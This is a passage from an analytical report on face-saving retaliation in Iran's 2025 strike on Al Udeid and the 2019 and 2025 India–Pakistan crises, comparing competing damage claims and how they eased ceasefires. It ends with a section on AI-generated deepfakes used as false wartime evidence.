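After Iran retaliated, its top security body, the Supreme National Security Council, announced that Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, China Daily reported. Iranians could take the matching number as full revenge, while Americans could take it as a promise that Iran would go no further. The council also quoted a Quranic verse that justifies revenge but limits it to a response in kind: "assault him in the same way that he has assaulted you", in India TV's translation.

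The numbers match only if the American cruise missiles are left out, and an Iranian missile carries a far smaller warhead than a 30,000-pound bomb. Iran also may not have fired 14 missiles. Trump gave that number too, and said that Iran had announced it beforehand, but Qatar's military counted 19, and Al-Ansari later spoke of 20. If Qatar's count was right, Iran fired more missiles than it claimed. The discrepancy made little difference to how others understood the attack, since Washington repeated Iran's number and the Associated Press' *Iran says missile attack matched number of US bombs* took the claim as a sign that Iran probably wanted to de-escalate.

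The base suited this double purpose. It is the forward headquarters of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, so the Revolutionary Guards could boast of hitting the "largest strategic asset of the U.S. terrorist army" in the region. It was also hardened, largely evacuated and, as the council pointed out, some distance from residential areas. Iran could instead have struck American targets in Iraq, Syria or the United Arab Emirates, or warships in the Persian Gulf, the Red Sea or the eastern Mediterranean, according to The Week's *Why Iran's attack on US base in Qatar was a carefully choreographed* (2025). A warship would have been a much worse choice for a harmless strike, because its crew could not have evacuated beforehand.

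Iran also knew roughly what would make the US retaliate. Trump had made it clear early in the conflict that he would not retaliate as long as no Americans were hurt, according to *These strikes look like an Iranian escalation. They're likely the opposite* (Tlozek, 2025).

The operation's name was meant for Iranians. The armed forces called it Besharat Fatah, which Rudaw translates as "Tidings of Victory", and launched it under the sacred code phrase "Aba Abdullah Al-Hussein", quoted in NDTV's *Targeted US Base With Devastating, Powerful Missile Attack*. The phrase is a title of Husayn, the Prophet Muhammad's grandson, whom Shia Muslims mourn as a martyr killed by a much stronger army. It would have meant far more to many Iranians than to the Pentagon.

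In a separate message to Qatar, the council promised that the strike posed no threat to "our friendly and brotherly country" (The New Arab, *Iran fires missiles at US base in Qatar*) and that Iran would keep up its "warm ties" with Doha. Iran had spent several years improving relations with its Gulf neighbours and did not want a strike meant for the United States to undo that progress.

### What did the missiles hit?

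The governments involved published very different damage claims.

| Source of the claim | Date (2025) | Missiles fired | Missiles that hit the base | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian authorities | 23 June | 14 | 6 | Base "smashed" |
| Donald Trump | 23 June | 14 | None; one "set free" | "Hardly any" |
| Qatar's military | 23 June | 19 | 1 | No losses |
| Pentagon | 11 July | Not given | 1 | "Minimal" |

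On the night of the attack, CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) announced that Patriot batteries had defeated it. Trump wrote that the defenders had shot down 13 missiles and let the other one go because it was heading in a "nonthreatening direction". Three days later Caine mentioned "reports of something getting through", but gave no details.

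Commercial satellite images showed the damage at the US air base in Qatar. *Iranian missile attack struck inside US airbase in Qatar, Pentagon confirms* (Farahzad) includes an image from 24 June with a blackened smear where a white dome had stood. *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome* (Gambrell, 2025) compares images from the morning of the attack with others from 25 June onwards. In the later images, the dome, which had housed a $15 million satellite terminal for secure communications, was gone. A nearby building had some damage, and the rest of the base looked largely untouched. On 11 July, hours after Gambrell's report, the Pentagon acknowledged that a ballistic missile had hit the dome.

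Iran's claim of six hits looks false, since the images show only one. Trump's version was also wrong. If his count is right, the missile he said had gone off harmlessly destroyed the terminal. Qatar correctly counted one hit, although its prime minister said the missile had fallen in an open area.

Some of Iran's boasts exaggerated a real hit. The hardline cleric Ahmad Alamolhoda claimed the attack had destroyed all the base's equipment and completely cut its command links to other American bases. The Pentagon said the base remained fully operational, but the missile had hit communications equipment. Gambrell suggests an adviser to Khamenei who made a similar claim may have known about the dome.

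The Pentagon took 18 days to confirm that Iran had hit a satellite dish. By then the ceasefire had held for more than two weeks, and nobody in Washington was calling for revenge. The delay may have had nothing to do with keeping the peace, because armies have good reason not to tell an enemy how accurate its strikes were. But it left Americans believing through the most dangerous days that Iran had hit nothing, while Iranians were hearing that the attack had hit almost all its targets.

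### What Iranians heard and what foreigners heard

Iranian state television called the attack on the US base in Qatar "powerful", and the Revolutionary Guards called it "devastating". The news agency Tasnim reported missile attacks on American bases in Iraq as well as Qatar, according to Michigan Public's *Iran attacks a U.S. base in Qatar* (2025), though other reports contradicted the claim about Iraq. Meanwhile, three Iranian officials told the New York Times that Iran had felt compelled to retaliate symbolically, but had done so in a way that offered "all sides an exit ramp", according to TRT World's *Iran gave prior warning to Qatar before attacking US base*.

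Iran's messages to its domestic and foreign audiences partly overlapped. The council's public statement, which any Iranian could read, praised the "powerful armed forces" for striking an American base, but it also reassured Qatar and noted that Iran had fired as many missiles as the US had dropped bombs. The government left it to anonymous officials to tell foreign reporters that it had warned the enemy and that the strike was symbolic.

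Eisenstadt, of the Washington Institute, points out that Iranian officials also played down the damage from the American bombs. On 26 June Khamenei said the strikes "did nothing significant", while Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. These claims contradicted each other, but both made it easier to stop, because Khamenei's gave Iran less to avenge and Trump's left the United States with no need to bomb the programme again.

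The American claim was the harder of the two to sustain because the American press could challenge it. Reporters soon obtained a leaked intelligence report suggesting that the bombing had achieved less than the administration claimed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, angrily accused them of undermining the troops.

### Trump's thanks

On the evening of 23 June, Trump called the attack "very weak", wrote that the Iranians had "gotten it all out of their 'system'", and thanked Iran "for giving us early notice". By belittling the attack, he signalled to Americans that there was nothing to avenge, and his thanks let Tehran know that he understood the strike as limited and did not mean to answer it. He could then leave it unanswered without appearing to back down. DePetris credits him for this, writing that Iran's leaders had "gifted Trump an off-ramp" and that he took it.

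By thanking Iran for its warning, Trump also made the warning public, which is one way a staged strike can go wrong. Any embarrassment among Iranian hardliners did not stop the ceasefire, and the state's control of broadcasting may have helped. The government may also have needed less from the strike than its rhetoric suggested. After ten days of Israeli bombing, not everyone whose support it needed wanted more fighting, so it could lose support by continuing the war as well as by ending it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) mentions reports that members of the Iranian elite, including some moderate leaders, had tried to press Khamenei to accept a ceasefire, or to sideline him.

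At a NATO summit on 25 June, Trump said that the Iranians had asked him, "Is one o'clock OK?", and that he had told them it was fine. Pentagon officials privately struggled to explain the remark, according to *Trump Said He OK'd Iran's Plan to Strike Al Udeid* (2025), and one said that military leaders did not believe the president had allowed the attack. Iran fired the missiles at about half past twelve Washington time, roughly the hour Trump gave.

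The remark was awkward for the US armed forces, because if Trump had approved the attack in advance, he had let Iran fire at American soldiers for the sake of a gesture. The day after the remark, Caine praised the 44 soldiers who had stayed behind, the youngest of them 21, and said they had taken part in what was probably the largest Patriot engagement in American military history. They had about two minutes to stop the missiles. When asked about the contrast between Trump's remark and Caine's account, Hegseth's office praised the troops.

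### The country in between

Iran retaliated against the United States by firing missiles at Qatar. *Qatar tells of huge cost of Iranian missile attack* (Porter, 2025) reports that Al-Ansari told a panel a week later, "This was not a harmless attack on Qatar." Qatar had closed its airspace for more than six hours, its national airline had diverted flights, and its reputation for safety had suffered. Al-Ansari also said that Qatar had used more than 200 missiles to stop the attack. That would be about ten for every Iranian missile, whereas a retired American air-defence officer whom Altman consulted estimated two to four. The real number may be much lower, and Qatar had reason to emphasize the harm it had suffered.

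Qatar's leaders now had their own domestic audience to satisfy. They condemned the attack, reserved the right to "respond directly", and complained to the UN Security Council. According to the Qatari foreign ministry's *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), the prime minister called the armed forces' defence of the country heroic and said that they had studied ways of hitting back, but that Qatar preferred diplomacy. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, phoned the emir the next day to express regret that the target had been in Qatar.

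Accounts differ on whether Iran warned Qatar. Reuters' source said that it had, and Iranian officials told the New York Times of close coordination. Al-Ansari told CNN that Qatar had no direct warning from Iran. He said it had intelligence from Washington and signs that missile batteries were moving, and was sure of the target only about an hour ahead. He was especially firm that Qatar had not approved the strike, saying, "I would not put my daughter under missiles". Both governments had something to gain from their versions, since Iranian officials wanted credit for restraint and Qatar could hardly tell its citizens that it had agreed to missiles over their capital. Iran may well have warned Qatar without asking permission, which would make both accounts partly true.

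Tlozek argues that Iran judged the United States correctly but may have misjudged Qatar. In 2020 Iran had used the same method in Iraq, where it had far more influence. This time it angered Gulf governments that had been restoring ties with Tehran and condemning the attacks on Iran. Saudi Arabia, which had blockaded Qatar a few years earlier, offered to put "all of its capabilities" at Qatar's disposal.

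Qatar's restraint mattered because the officials deciding how to respond were also needed as mediators. Al-Ansari recalled that they were discussing how to retaliate when Trump called. If someone in Doha had died, they would have found it much harder to spend the night negotiating on Iran's behalf. Deaths were a real possibility, despite the council's assurances. Air defences intercepted 11 of the missiles over Doha, and a photographer found the remains of one on a pavement.

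The negotiators also had to protect the pride of Iran and Israel. Al-Ansari said they had to control "the political narrative" on both sides so that posturing did not wreck the deal. On 24 June, when the ceasefire was already shaky, the prime minister said nobody wanted to be the one to receive the final blow.

### Was the strike symbolic?

Most analysts see Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid as face-saving retaliation. In *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*, General Kenneth McKenzie, a former head of Central Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Iran would do "the absolute minimum" needed to satisfy the requirement to respond. Eisenstadt agrees, citing the warning, the small number of missiles and the choice of a hardened base. His agreement carries particular weight because he rejects the same reading of Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024.

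The absence of aircraft at Al Udeid is weak evidence that Iran gave warning of its attack, though The Week treats it as support for that claim. The Week's satellite image is from 19 June, before the United States had bombed Iran, so the Americans must have moved the aircraft for their own reasons. The image is still relevant to Iran's choice of target, because anyone could buy such images, and Iran could have known the runway was empty when it attacked the base.

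A shortage of launchers might explain why Iran fired so few missiles at Al Udeid, but it does not explain why Iran gave warning. Israel had been hunting the launchers for ten days, and Iran's barrages against Israel had shrunk. But Iran fired several more salvos at Israel within hours of the attack on Al Udeid, so it had not run out. Qatar is also less than 200 kilometres from Iran, within range of missiles that cannot reach Israel, and American officials said that Iran used some of these. Israel's campaign had probably made Iran's leaders more anxious to avoid a war with the United States.

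Strong air defences explain why only one missile got through, but not why Iran fired so few. *Ministries of Defense, Interior, Foreign Affairs* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Iran fired 65 ballistic missiles at Qatar at the start of the 2026 war and that two reached Al Udeid. The defenders therefore stopped about 97% of them, close to the 95% or so they stopped in June 2025 by Qatar's original count. The later barrage is only a rough guide to what Iran could have fired in 2025, because Iran had eight months to rebuild between the two attacks.

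The destroyed dome is the best evidence that the strike was not purely symbolic. A missile is unlikely to hit a single valuable dome on a large base by accident, so Iran was probably aiming at real equipment and relying on the Patriots to stop most of what it fired. This limited the likely harm, but if six missiles had got through, as Iran claimed, they could have killed some of the 44 soldiers, and Trump could not have thanked Iran.

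It is unclear whether the strike helped bring about the ceasefire or merely preceded it. Qatar had been carrying messages since at least the day before. According to some reports, Tehran asked Gulf governments to press Trump for a ceasefire, and according to others, Netanyahu discussed one with Trump the day after the American bombing. Five and a half hours is also very little time to arrange a truce from nothing. But Al-Ansari said Trump made his request only after the missiles had landed, and Prothom Alo's *How Iran's 'telegraphed' strikes on Qatari soil paved way to Israel truce* quotes a source saying that Doha then "persuaded" Tehran to stop. Even if the terms were nearly ready by Monday afternoon, Iran's leaders had a reason to fire first, because they could then tell Iranians that they had stopped after hitting America's largest base in the region rather than after America had bombed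 Fordow.

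## How did India and Pakistan both claim victory in 2019 and 2025?

In both February 2019 and May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani governments each told their people that they had won, and the fighting stopped. The two countries still disagree about what happened over Kashmir in 2019 and during the four days of fighting in 2025. By contrast, the United States and Iran's public disagreement about whether a missile had damaged Al Udeid ended after 18 days, when the Pentagon admitted that one had.

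India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and both claim Kashmir. A military boundary called the Line of Control divides the region between them. Each crisis began when militants killed many Indians in the part India administers. India blamed groups that operate from Pakistan, Pakistan denied any involvement, and India then struck targets on Pakistani-held territory. Those strikes opened the exchange between the two states, but Indians see them as a response to the militants' attack. Both governments saw themselves as retaliating, and both had a home audience that wanted an attack avenged.

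### February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. India was about to hold a general election. On 26 February Indian jets attacked a hilltop religious school near the Pakistani town of Balakot. India's foreign secretary called this a "non-military pre-emptive action" against a Jaish training camp and said it had killed a very large number of militants. Amit Shah, president of the ruling party, later put the number at more than 250. Pakistan's armed forces said the bombs had fallen among trees and killed nobody.

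The next day Pakistani jets fired at open ground on the Indian side of the Line of Control. Pakistan said its pilots had deliberately avoided military targets to show that they could have hit them. India said the jets had been attacking military installations and that Indian fighters had driven them off. A crater in an empty field is consistent with either account, but if Pakistan's is true, the strike was almost a textbook case of face-saving retaliation.

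In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, announced on 28 February that he would free Varthaman as a gesture of peace, and the pilot walked across the border the next evening. His return suited both governments. Khan could appear both strong and generous, while India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, welcomed the pilot home as a hero and later suggested at an election rally that Pakistan had let him go for fear of Indian missiles.

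Later evidence has undermined India's claim about Balakot. Satellite images from 4 March, which Reuters published, showed the school's buildings still standing, with no visible holes in their roofs. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute noticed that the bombs had all landed at similar distances from the buildings, and suspected an error in the targeting data. Indian officials replied that the bombs were designed to pierce a roof and explode inside, leaving only a small hole. Pakistan weakened its own case by keeping reporters away from the school for six weeks.

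India also said that Varthaman had shot down a Pakistani F-16 before he was hit, and gave him a medal for it. That April, the magazine *Foreign Policy* reported that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing, though the Pentagon then said it was unaware of any such count. India's air force released radar images that it said showed the F-16 disappearing.

Pakistan also makes a doubtful claim. Niazi (2026), an analyst at a Pakistani air-power institute, repeats that Pakistan shot down a Su-30MKI as well as the MiG-21. No wreckage of a Su-30 has turned up, and in October 2019 India flew what it said was the same aircraft in a parade. Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters during the battle, killing seven people. The air force chief admitted this "big mistake" only after the election.

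### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow near Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Kashmir. Survivors said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. Modi came under growing pressure at home to retaliate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs what followed.

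India struck nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May. Two of them, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and had long-standing links to the militant groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. The operation's name, Sindoor, refers to the red powder that married Hindu women wear, and so to the women widowed in the Pahalgam attack. India stressed that it had hit no military targets. It said the strikes had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they had killed 40 civilians, including 15 children. Clary doubts that many militants were there, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been emptying likely targets.

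India probably lost aircraft because of its restraint. In RUSI's *Calibrated Force*, Walter Ladwig of King's College London reports that, according to Indian officials, pilots had orders not to attack Pakistani aircraft first or destroy air defences in advance. He attributes the losses directly to those rules. Ladwig (2026) is more cautious in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, where he reports that an Indian defence attaché blamed political restrictions but senior commanders denied that politicians had interfered. Either way, the Pakistani air defences that India had left alone were ready to fire, and Pakistani fighters attacked from their own side of the border. Layton (2025) says India lost a Rafale, its best French-built fighter, at a range of about 180 kilometres and then kept its crewed aircraft out of action for two days.

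Clary thinks the crisis could have ended that morning. India had punished Pakistan, and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses in return. But Pakistan's leaders apparently did not think shooting down attacking aircraft was enough. Their military spokesman said on 9 May that Pakistan had so far only defended itself, and that the Indians "should take a hit". In 2019 Pakistan had both shot down a jet and carried out its own raid.

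On the night of 7–8 May, Pakistan sent drones towards at least 15 places in northern and western India, according to the Indian government. Pakistan denied it, and kept denying such raids until the last night of the fighting. India responded on 8 May by attacking air-defence radars, including one in Lahore, and described its response as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed their government thought there had been no drone raid, so they saw India's restrained response as new aggression. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before. Pakistan may have denied the raids to keep them from looking like escalation, but the denial increased the pressure on it to escalate.

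After a second night of drones came the heaviest attacks of the crisis. In the early hours of 10 May, India struck at least ten sites as well as Nur Khan air base, which is close enough to Islamabad that the strike woke people there. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones in an operation called Bunyan-um-Marsoos, a Quranic phrase for a solid structure. Each government presented its own attack as a response to the other's. At 1.45 a.m. Pakistan's spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which hit Indian territory. There is no evidence for this, and Clary wonders whether the claim was a pretext for Pakistan's missiles or a misreading of Indian preparations. He thinks neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate.

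Satellite images confirm that India hit most of the air bases it named, cratering runways and damaging hangars, though the strikes probably didn't put the bases out of use for long. Pakistan claimed "major damages" at 15 Indian bases. India admitted limited damage at four sites, and no satellite image clearly shows any damage. Pakistan's drones carried small warheads that might leave little damage visible from space, but its ballistic missiles carried larger ones, so Clary concludes that many or all of the missiles missed or were intercepted.

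By then the exchange had become too destructive to count as face-saving retaliation. Ladwig calls India's method "bounded punishment", meaning repeated strikes that cause real harm but stay within limits, rather than a symbolic raid. Shelling along the Line of Control also killed more than 50 people, possibly most of the conflict's dead, but their deaths drew less political attention than the jets and air bases.

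### How many aircraft did each side lose?

Pakistan first claimed to have shot down five Indian jets (three Rafales, a MiG-29 and a Su-30), according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The claim soon rose to six, and Niazi now writes of seven, including four Rafales. During the fighting, India would not discuss its losses. Its defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, first admitted some on 31 May, three weeks after the ceasefire, according to The Standard's *Indian Army Chief Confirms Downing of Jets by Pakistan*. He called the figure of six "absolutely incorrect" but gave no other. India's air force chief later claimed that India had destroyed about a dozen Pakistani aircraft, without offering evidence (Sen, 2025, *India Says It Destroyed US, China-Made Jets in Pakistan Conflict*). Pakistan says it lost none.

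The best outside evidence of India's aircraft losses is wreckage. Clary relies partly on a *Washington Post* investigation that found three crash sites in India and identified wreckage from a Rafale and a Mirage 2000. The Swiss military historian Adrien Fontanellaz published the most detailed foreign study in January 2026. According to ThePrint's *IAF achieved air superiority in Op Sindoor, forced Pakistan to seek ceasefire*, he counted at least one Rafale, whose serial number he gives as BS001, one Mirage 2000 and a third fighter, either a MiG-29 or a Su-30.

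| Who counted | Indian aircraft lost | Pakistani aircraft lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan's government, May 2025 | 6 | 0 |
| India's government, 2025 | Some, number withheld | About 12 |
| Stimson Center, May 2025 | Up to 4 | No clear evidence |
| Fontanellaz, January 2026 | At least 3 | Reports both sides' claims |
| Ladwig, February 2026 | At least 2 | No count |

These outside estimates overlap because they draw on much of the same wreckage, and Ladwig cites both Clary and Fontanellaz. The Wire reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, in its 2026 survey of the world's armed forces, also accepts that India lost aircraft and thinks a Chinese-made missile may have contributed. Three Indian aircraft lost is a reasonable estimate, and the losses of the Rafale and the Mirage are close to certain.

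Pakistan's losses are harder to establish because most of the aircraft supposedly hit were inside hangars. Fontanellaz reports India's assessment that it destroyed four or five F-16s on the ground, along with a transport aircraft and an Erieye, a Swedish-built radar plane. Pakistan says the Erieye was only lightly damaged, though the strike killed five of its personnel. Fontanellaz has since contributed to an anniversary paper with an Indian air-power institute (Naik and Fontanellaz, 2026, *When Strategy Met Geopolitics*), so his conclusion that India won control of the air calls for some caution. The same connection makes his count of Indian losses more persuasive, because that count is unfavourable to India.

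The argument resumed in November 2026, when FlightGlobal's latest aviation directory listed 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35, and seven Pakistani Erieyes, down from nine, according to Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026). A Pakistani broadcaster ran the story as *British journal backs Pakistan's claim of downing several Indian Rafales* (Dunya News, 2026), a headline that leaves out the Erieyes. India's defence ministry said that all 36 of the Rafales it had bought were intact. An Indian news agency had made the same case in June, citing a maintenance tender that covered all 36 (Prokerala, *'Disinformation debunked'*, 2026). This evidence settles little, because aircraft can drop off a list of active ones without being shot down, and an air force that wanted to hide a loss would hardly reveal it in a public tender.

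Some of the false claims may be honest mistakes. Fontanellaz writes that both sides seem to have counted long-range kills mainly from radar and electronic signals. A target can vanish from a radar screen because it has dived behind a mountain or jammed the signal. Pakistan's first list of five downed aircraft did not include a Mirage 2000, although the wreckage of one turned up, so Pakistan may not have known exactly what it had hit. The same problem affects the radar images that India released in 2019 as proof that it had shot down an F-16.

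### Why two victories made it easier to stop

In *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), the London research group BASIC attributes the end of past crises partly to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force a humiliating defeat on the other. Ladwig writes that by the evening of 10 May both governments judged they could stop "without loss of face". He infers this from their behaviour, since the records of their deliberations are still secret.

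Both governments could claim victory partly because each was speaking mostly to its own public. India had blocked the YouTube channels of leading Pakistani broadcasters in April, and Pakistan had long kept Indian channels off its television. Some Indian channels falsely reported the fall of Islamabad, and deepfakes and old footage circulated in both countries. Even Clary's careful study has been used to support both claims. South Asia Times' *The Stimson Center Report and the Shattered Indian Narrative* presents it as support for Pakistan's claims, while a January 2026 opinion piece is headlined *India Performed Creditably In May 2025 India-Pakistan War, Says Stimson Centre Analyst*. Each piece reflects half of Clary's argument, which is that India probably lost several aircraft on the first night and that Pakistan did almost no visible damage afterwards.

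Nobody could quickly check the damage, and most of the published satellite analysis came out days later. By Clary's timeline, Pakistan agreed to seek a ceasefire before it could have properly assessed what its missiles had hit. Its commanders may have believed they had done enough to restore deterrence, and they had not yet seen evidence otherwise. If they had received satellite images of undamaged Indian bases within the hour, they might have felt obliged to fire again.

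India benefited from neither confirming nor denying the loss of a Rafale on 7 May, because announcing it would have given the Indian public something new to avenge. Ladwig points out that India did not retaliate for the loss straight away. He adds that the silence also had a drawback, because Pakistan's version spread around the world while India said little. Both governments seem to have kept quiet about some of the most dangerous events. Indian strikes on 10 May hit underground complexes at Murid and near Sargodha, where Pakistan is thought to store nuclear warheads. Satellite images confirm the strikes, but India did not mention them, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, a French summary of Fontanellaz's study.

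Each government also had a real success to point to. In 2025, Pakistan shot down modern jets, while India hit militant sites in Punjab and then air bases across Pakistan. An Indian could believe everything true in the Pakistani account and still think that India had won, because the two countries measured success differently. The same was true in 2019, when India bombed Pakistan proper for the first time since 1971 and Pakistan captured a pilot.

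A conflict can continue even when both sides can plausibly claim victory. Both governments could do so by the morning of 7 May 2025, but the fighting went on for three more days. By 10 May, Pakistan had also fired missiles at India, India had hit Pakistani air bases hard, and Washington had stepped in. Any of these may have mattered more than each side's ability to claim victory. That ability probably made it easier for leaders to stop if they already wanted to.

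### Who ended the fighting in 2025?

Donald Trump announced the ceasefire on social media at 5.25 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, crediting "a long night of talks mediated by the United States". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, added that the two countries would discuss a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India announced the ceasefire half an hour later without mentioning talks or the United States, and soon denied that it had agreed to either the agenda or the site.

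India says Pakistan's military asked for a ceasefire over the hotline between the two armies and India granted it, while Pakistan says Trump brought the ceasefire about. Pakistan nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize, and in June 2026 its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said the country would remain grateful to him, as Mishra (2026) reported in *Pakistan PM Shehbaz Sharif Says Islamabad Will Remain Grateful To Trump*.

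The known times support part of each account. Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, by 8.30 a.m. Indian time. The Pakistani officer in charge of the hotline first called his Indian counterpart at 9.15, but nobody picked up. India says the Indian general was in meetings. According to an Indian journalist close to Modi's government, Rubio also told India's foreign minister that Pakistan was willing to stop, and the minister replied that any offer had to come through the military channel. It is unclear whether they spoke before or after the first hotline call. The two officers agreed on a ceasefire directly, as India says, at 3.30 p.m., but Rubio had spoken to both governments before then.

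The disagreement matters because each government's version would embarrass the other. India has insisted since 1972 that the two countries must settle their disputes between themselves, and a mediator puts them on an equal footing. Malinbaum (2025), writing for the French institute Ifri, called the American announcement a diplomatic victory for Pakistan and said it infuriated New Delhi, which sees itself as the victim of Pakistani-sponsored terrorism. Pakistan would be humiliated by the version in which its generals kept calling an enemy who would not answer. Stopping at an American president's request is much easier to defend at home. One Pakistani diplomat argues that Washington stepped in because India was struggling, according to Nukta's *Why the US stepped in for India-Pakistan ceasefire*.

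The negotiators sent the offer through the hotline, which gave each side something true to cite. Clary suggests that Washington and New Delhi may have agreed in advance that India would deny the promise of wider talks. There is a precedent from 1968, when the United States signed an apology to North Korea to free the crew of the captured ship *Pueblo* and repudiated it at the same time.

Trump also had a home audience and wanted credit. His thanks to Iran in June 2025 had helped the United States and Iran to stop, but his claim to have reconciled India and Pakistan embarrassed India's government. Within days of the ceasefire, he was saying that he had used trade to end the fighting. India's foreign ministry replied that its leaders had not discussed trade with Washington during the crisis (PBS News, 2025, *India disputes Trump's claim that U.S. trade incentives led to ceasefire*). Trump has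 since described a threat instead of an inducement. In October 2026 he said he had threatened both countries with 250% tariffs, and by December the figure was 300%, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Takes Credit For Ending 2025 India-Pak Military Conflict Again* (2026). The threat is worse for Modi than the inducement. If Indians dislike giving in to American threats as much as the Chinese respondents described earlier did, Modi's government has good reason to keep denying the story.

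### What the victories cost later

Leaders who claim an easy victory may find it hard to offer their people less next time. Ladwig warned in May 2025 that home audiences might expect increasingly forceful responses, and Indian strikes had already grown since 2016. In his later chapter, he adds that nationalist media and social media reduced the room for quiet de-escalation. On the first anniversary, *The May 2025 aftermath* (2026), a column in The News, described Pakistan's "globally acclaimed air dominance". Group Captain V. P. Naik, the Indian officer who wrote with Fontanellaz, said the operation had restored deterrence and shown control over escalation. If each public believes its own side's claims, both will expect to win again.

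Military planners can also learn the wrong lesson. According to Fontanellaz, India's plan for 7 May was a more ambitious version of its 2019 raid, so it probably did not surprise Pakistan. India also seems to have assumed that Pakistani pilots would still refrain from firing at aircraft outside Pakistani airspace, and it underestimated the range of their missiles by about 50 kilometres. Niazi, the Pakistani analyst, instead blames the lesson that better aircraft would decide the next battle. Modi's remark in March 2019 that the result would have been different if India had already had its Rafales gives this view some support. If India had admitted more openly what went wrong in February 2019, someone might have challenged these assumptions.

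Pakistan could make a similar mistake about May 2025. It did succeed on the first night, but Fontanellaz argues that it could not have repeated that success by 10 May, because it had lost forward radars and Indian missiles threatened its radar planes. Pakistan also says it destroyed part of an S-400, India's most advanced air-defence system, but there is almost no public evidence for that. A commander who believed the claim might send pilots against the same defences in the next war.

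Armed forces do not have to believe their governments' publicity. India began attacking radars on 8 May, a day after losing its jets, which suggests that its commanders understood the problem at once. When Chauhan finally admitted the losses, he said what mattered was "what mistakes were made". But the Institute of Strategic Studies in Islamabad promptly treated his admission as an acceptance of Pakistan's account (*Narrative Cracks in Indian Deterrence*). Officers who expect an enemy to use their admissions this way have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes, even when their own side would learn from them. India published the names of six service personnel who died in the operation only in June 2026, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026).

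Misjudging the nuclear risk would be the most dangerous mistake. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks says India learned that it can carry out "calibrated retaliation" without causing a nuclear crisis. Ladwig found no public nuclear threats from either side. But on 9 May, before the strikes on the air bases, US Vice President JD Vance rang Modi after seeing what officials called alarming intelligence. The next morning Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and about three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. Clary does not know what had alarmed Washington, but it may have been preparations to fire conventional missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

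## What do AI-generated images do to wartime damage claims?

In May 2025, supporters of the Indian and Pakistani governments joined them in making damage claims and manufactured evidence, some of it with generative AI, which produces pictures, video or speech on request. State media did the same in Iran's wars of 2025 and 2026. A convincing, easily made picture of a burning air base is useful to a government that wants a weak strike to look strong.

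### A spokesman's false confession

On 8 May 2025, the day after India's first strikes, a deepfake video appeared in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, regretfully confirmed the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Someone had added an AI-generated voice to footage of a December 2024 press conference and altered his lip movements to match.

The most popular copy on X had about 825,000 views by 14 May, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a London research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The fact-checking site Alt News found that the Indian news channel News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the video, and that three Indian newspapers, the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal, had reported the confession as fact. All four later removed or rewrote their reports.

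An open-source investigator, who checks claims using public material, flagged the video the day it appeared, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. By the next afternoon, Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* had reported that Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, found the voice synthetic and out of sync with the lips. The two most popular copies on X never received a Community Note, a correction that users can attach to a post. After the fighting, Pakistani users shared a similar fake in which India's army chief admitted losing six jets and 250 soldiers, Dawn reported.

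A still image showing the Rawalpindi cricket stadium in ruins after an Indian attack reached far more people. One post of it drew 9.6 million views, according to Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*. That post had no Community Note either.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was the most senior official to cite a fake. On 15 May he told the Senate that a Daily Telegraph front page, dated 10 May, had called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies", and he offered this as foreign proof of victory. Geo Fact Check, part of a Pakistani broadcaster, reported in *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* that the page misspelled "Air Force" as "Aur Force" and was probably AI-generated. The Telegraph confirmed that it never printed the headline, according to Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air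 Force spreads online*.

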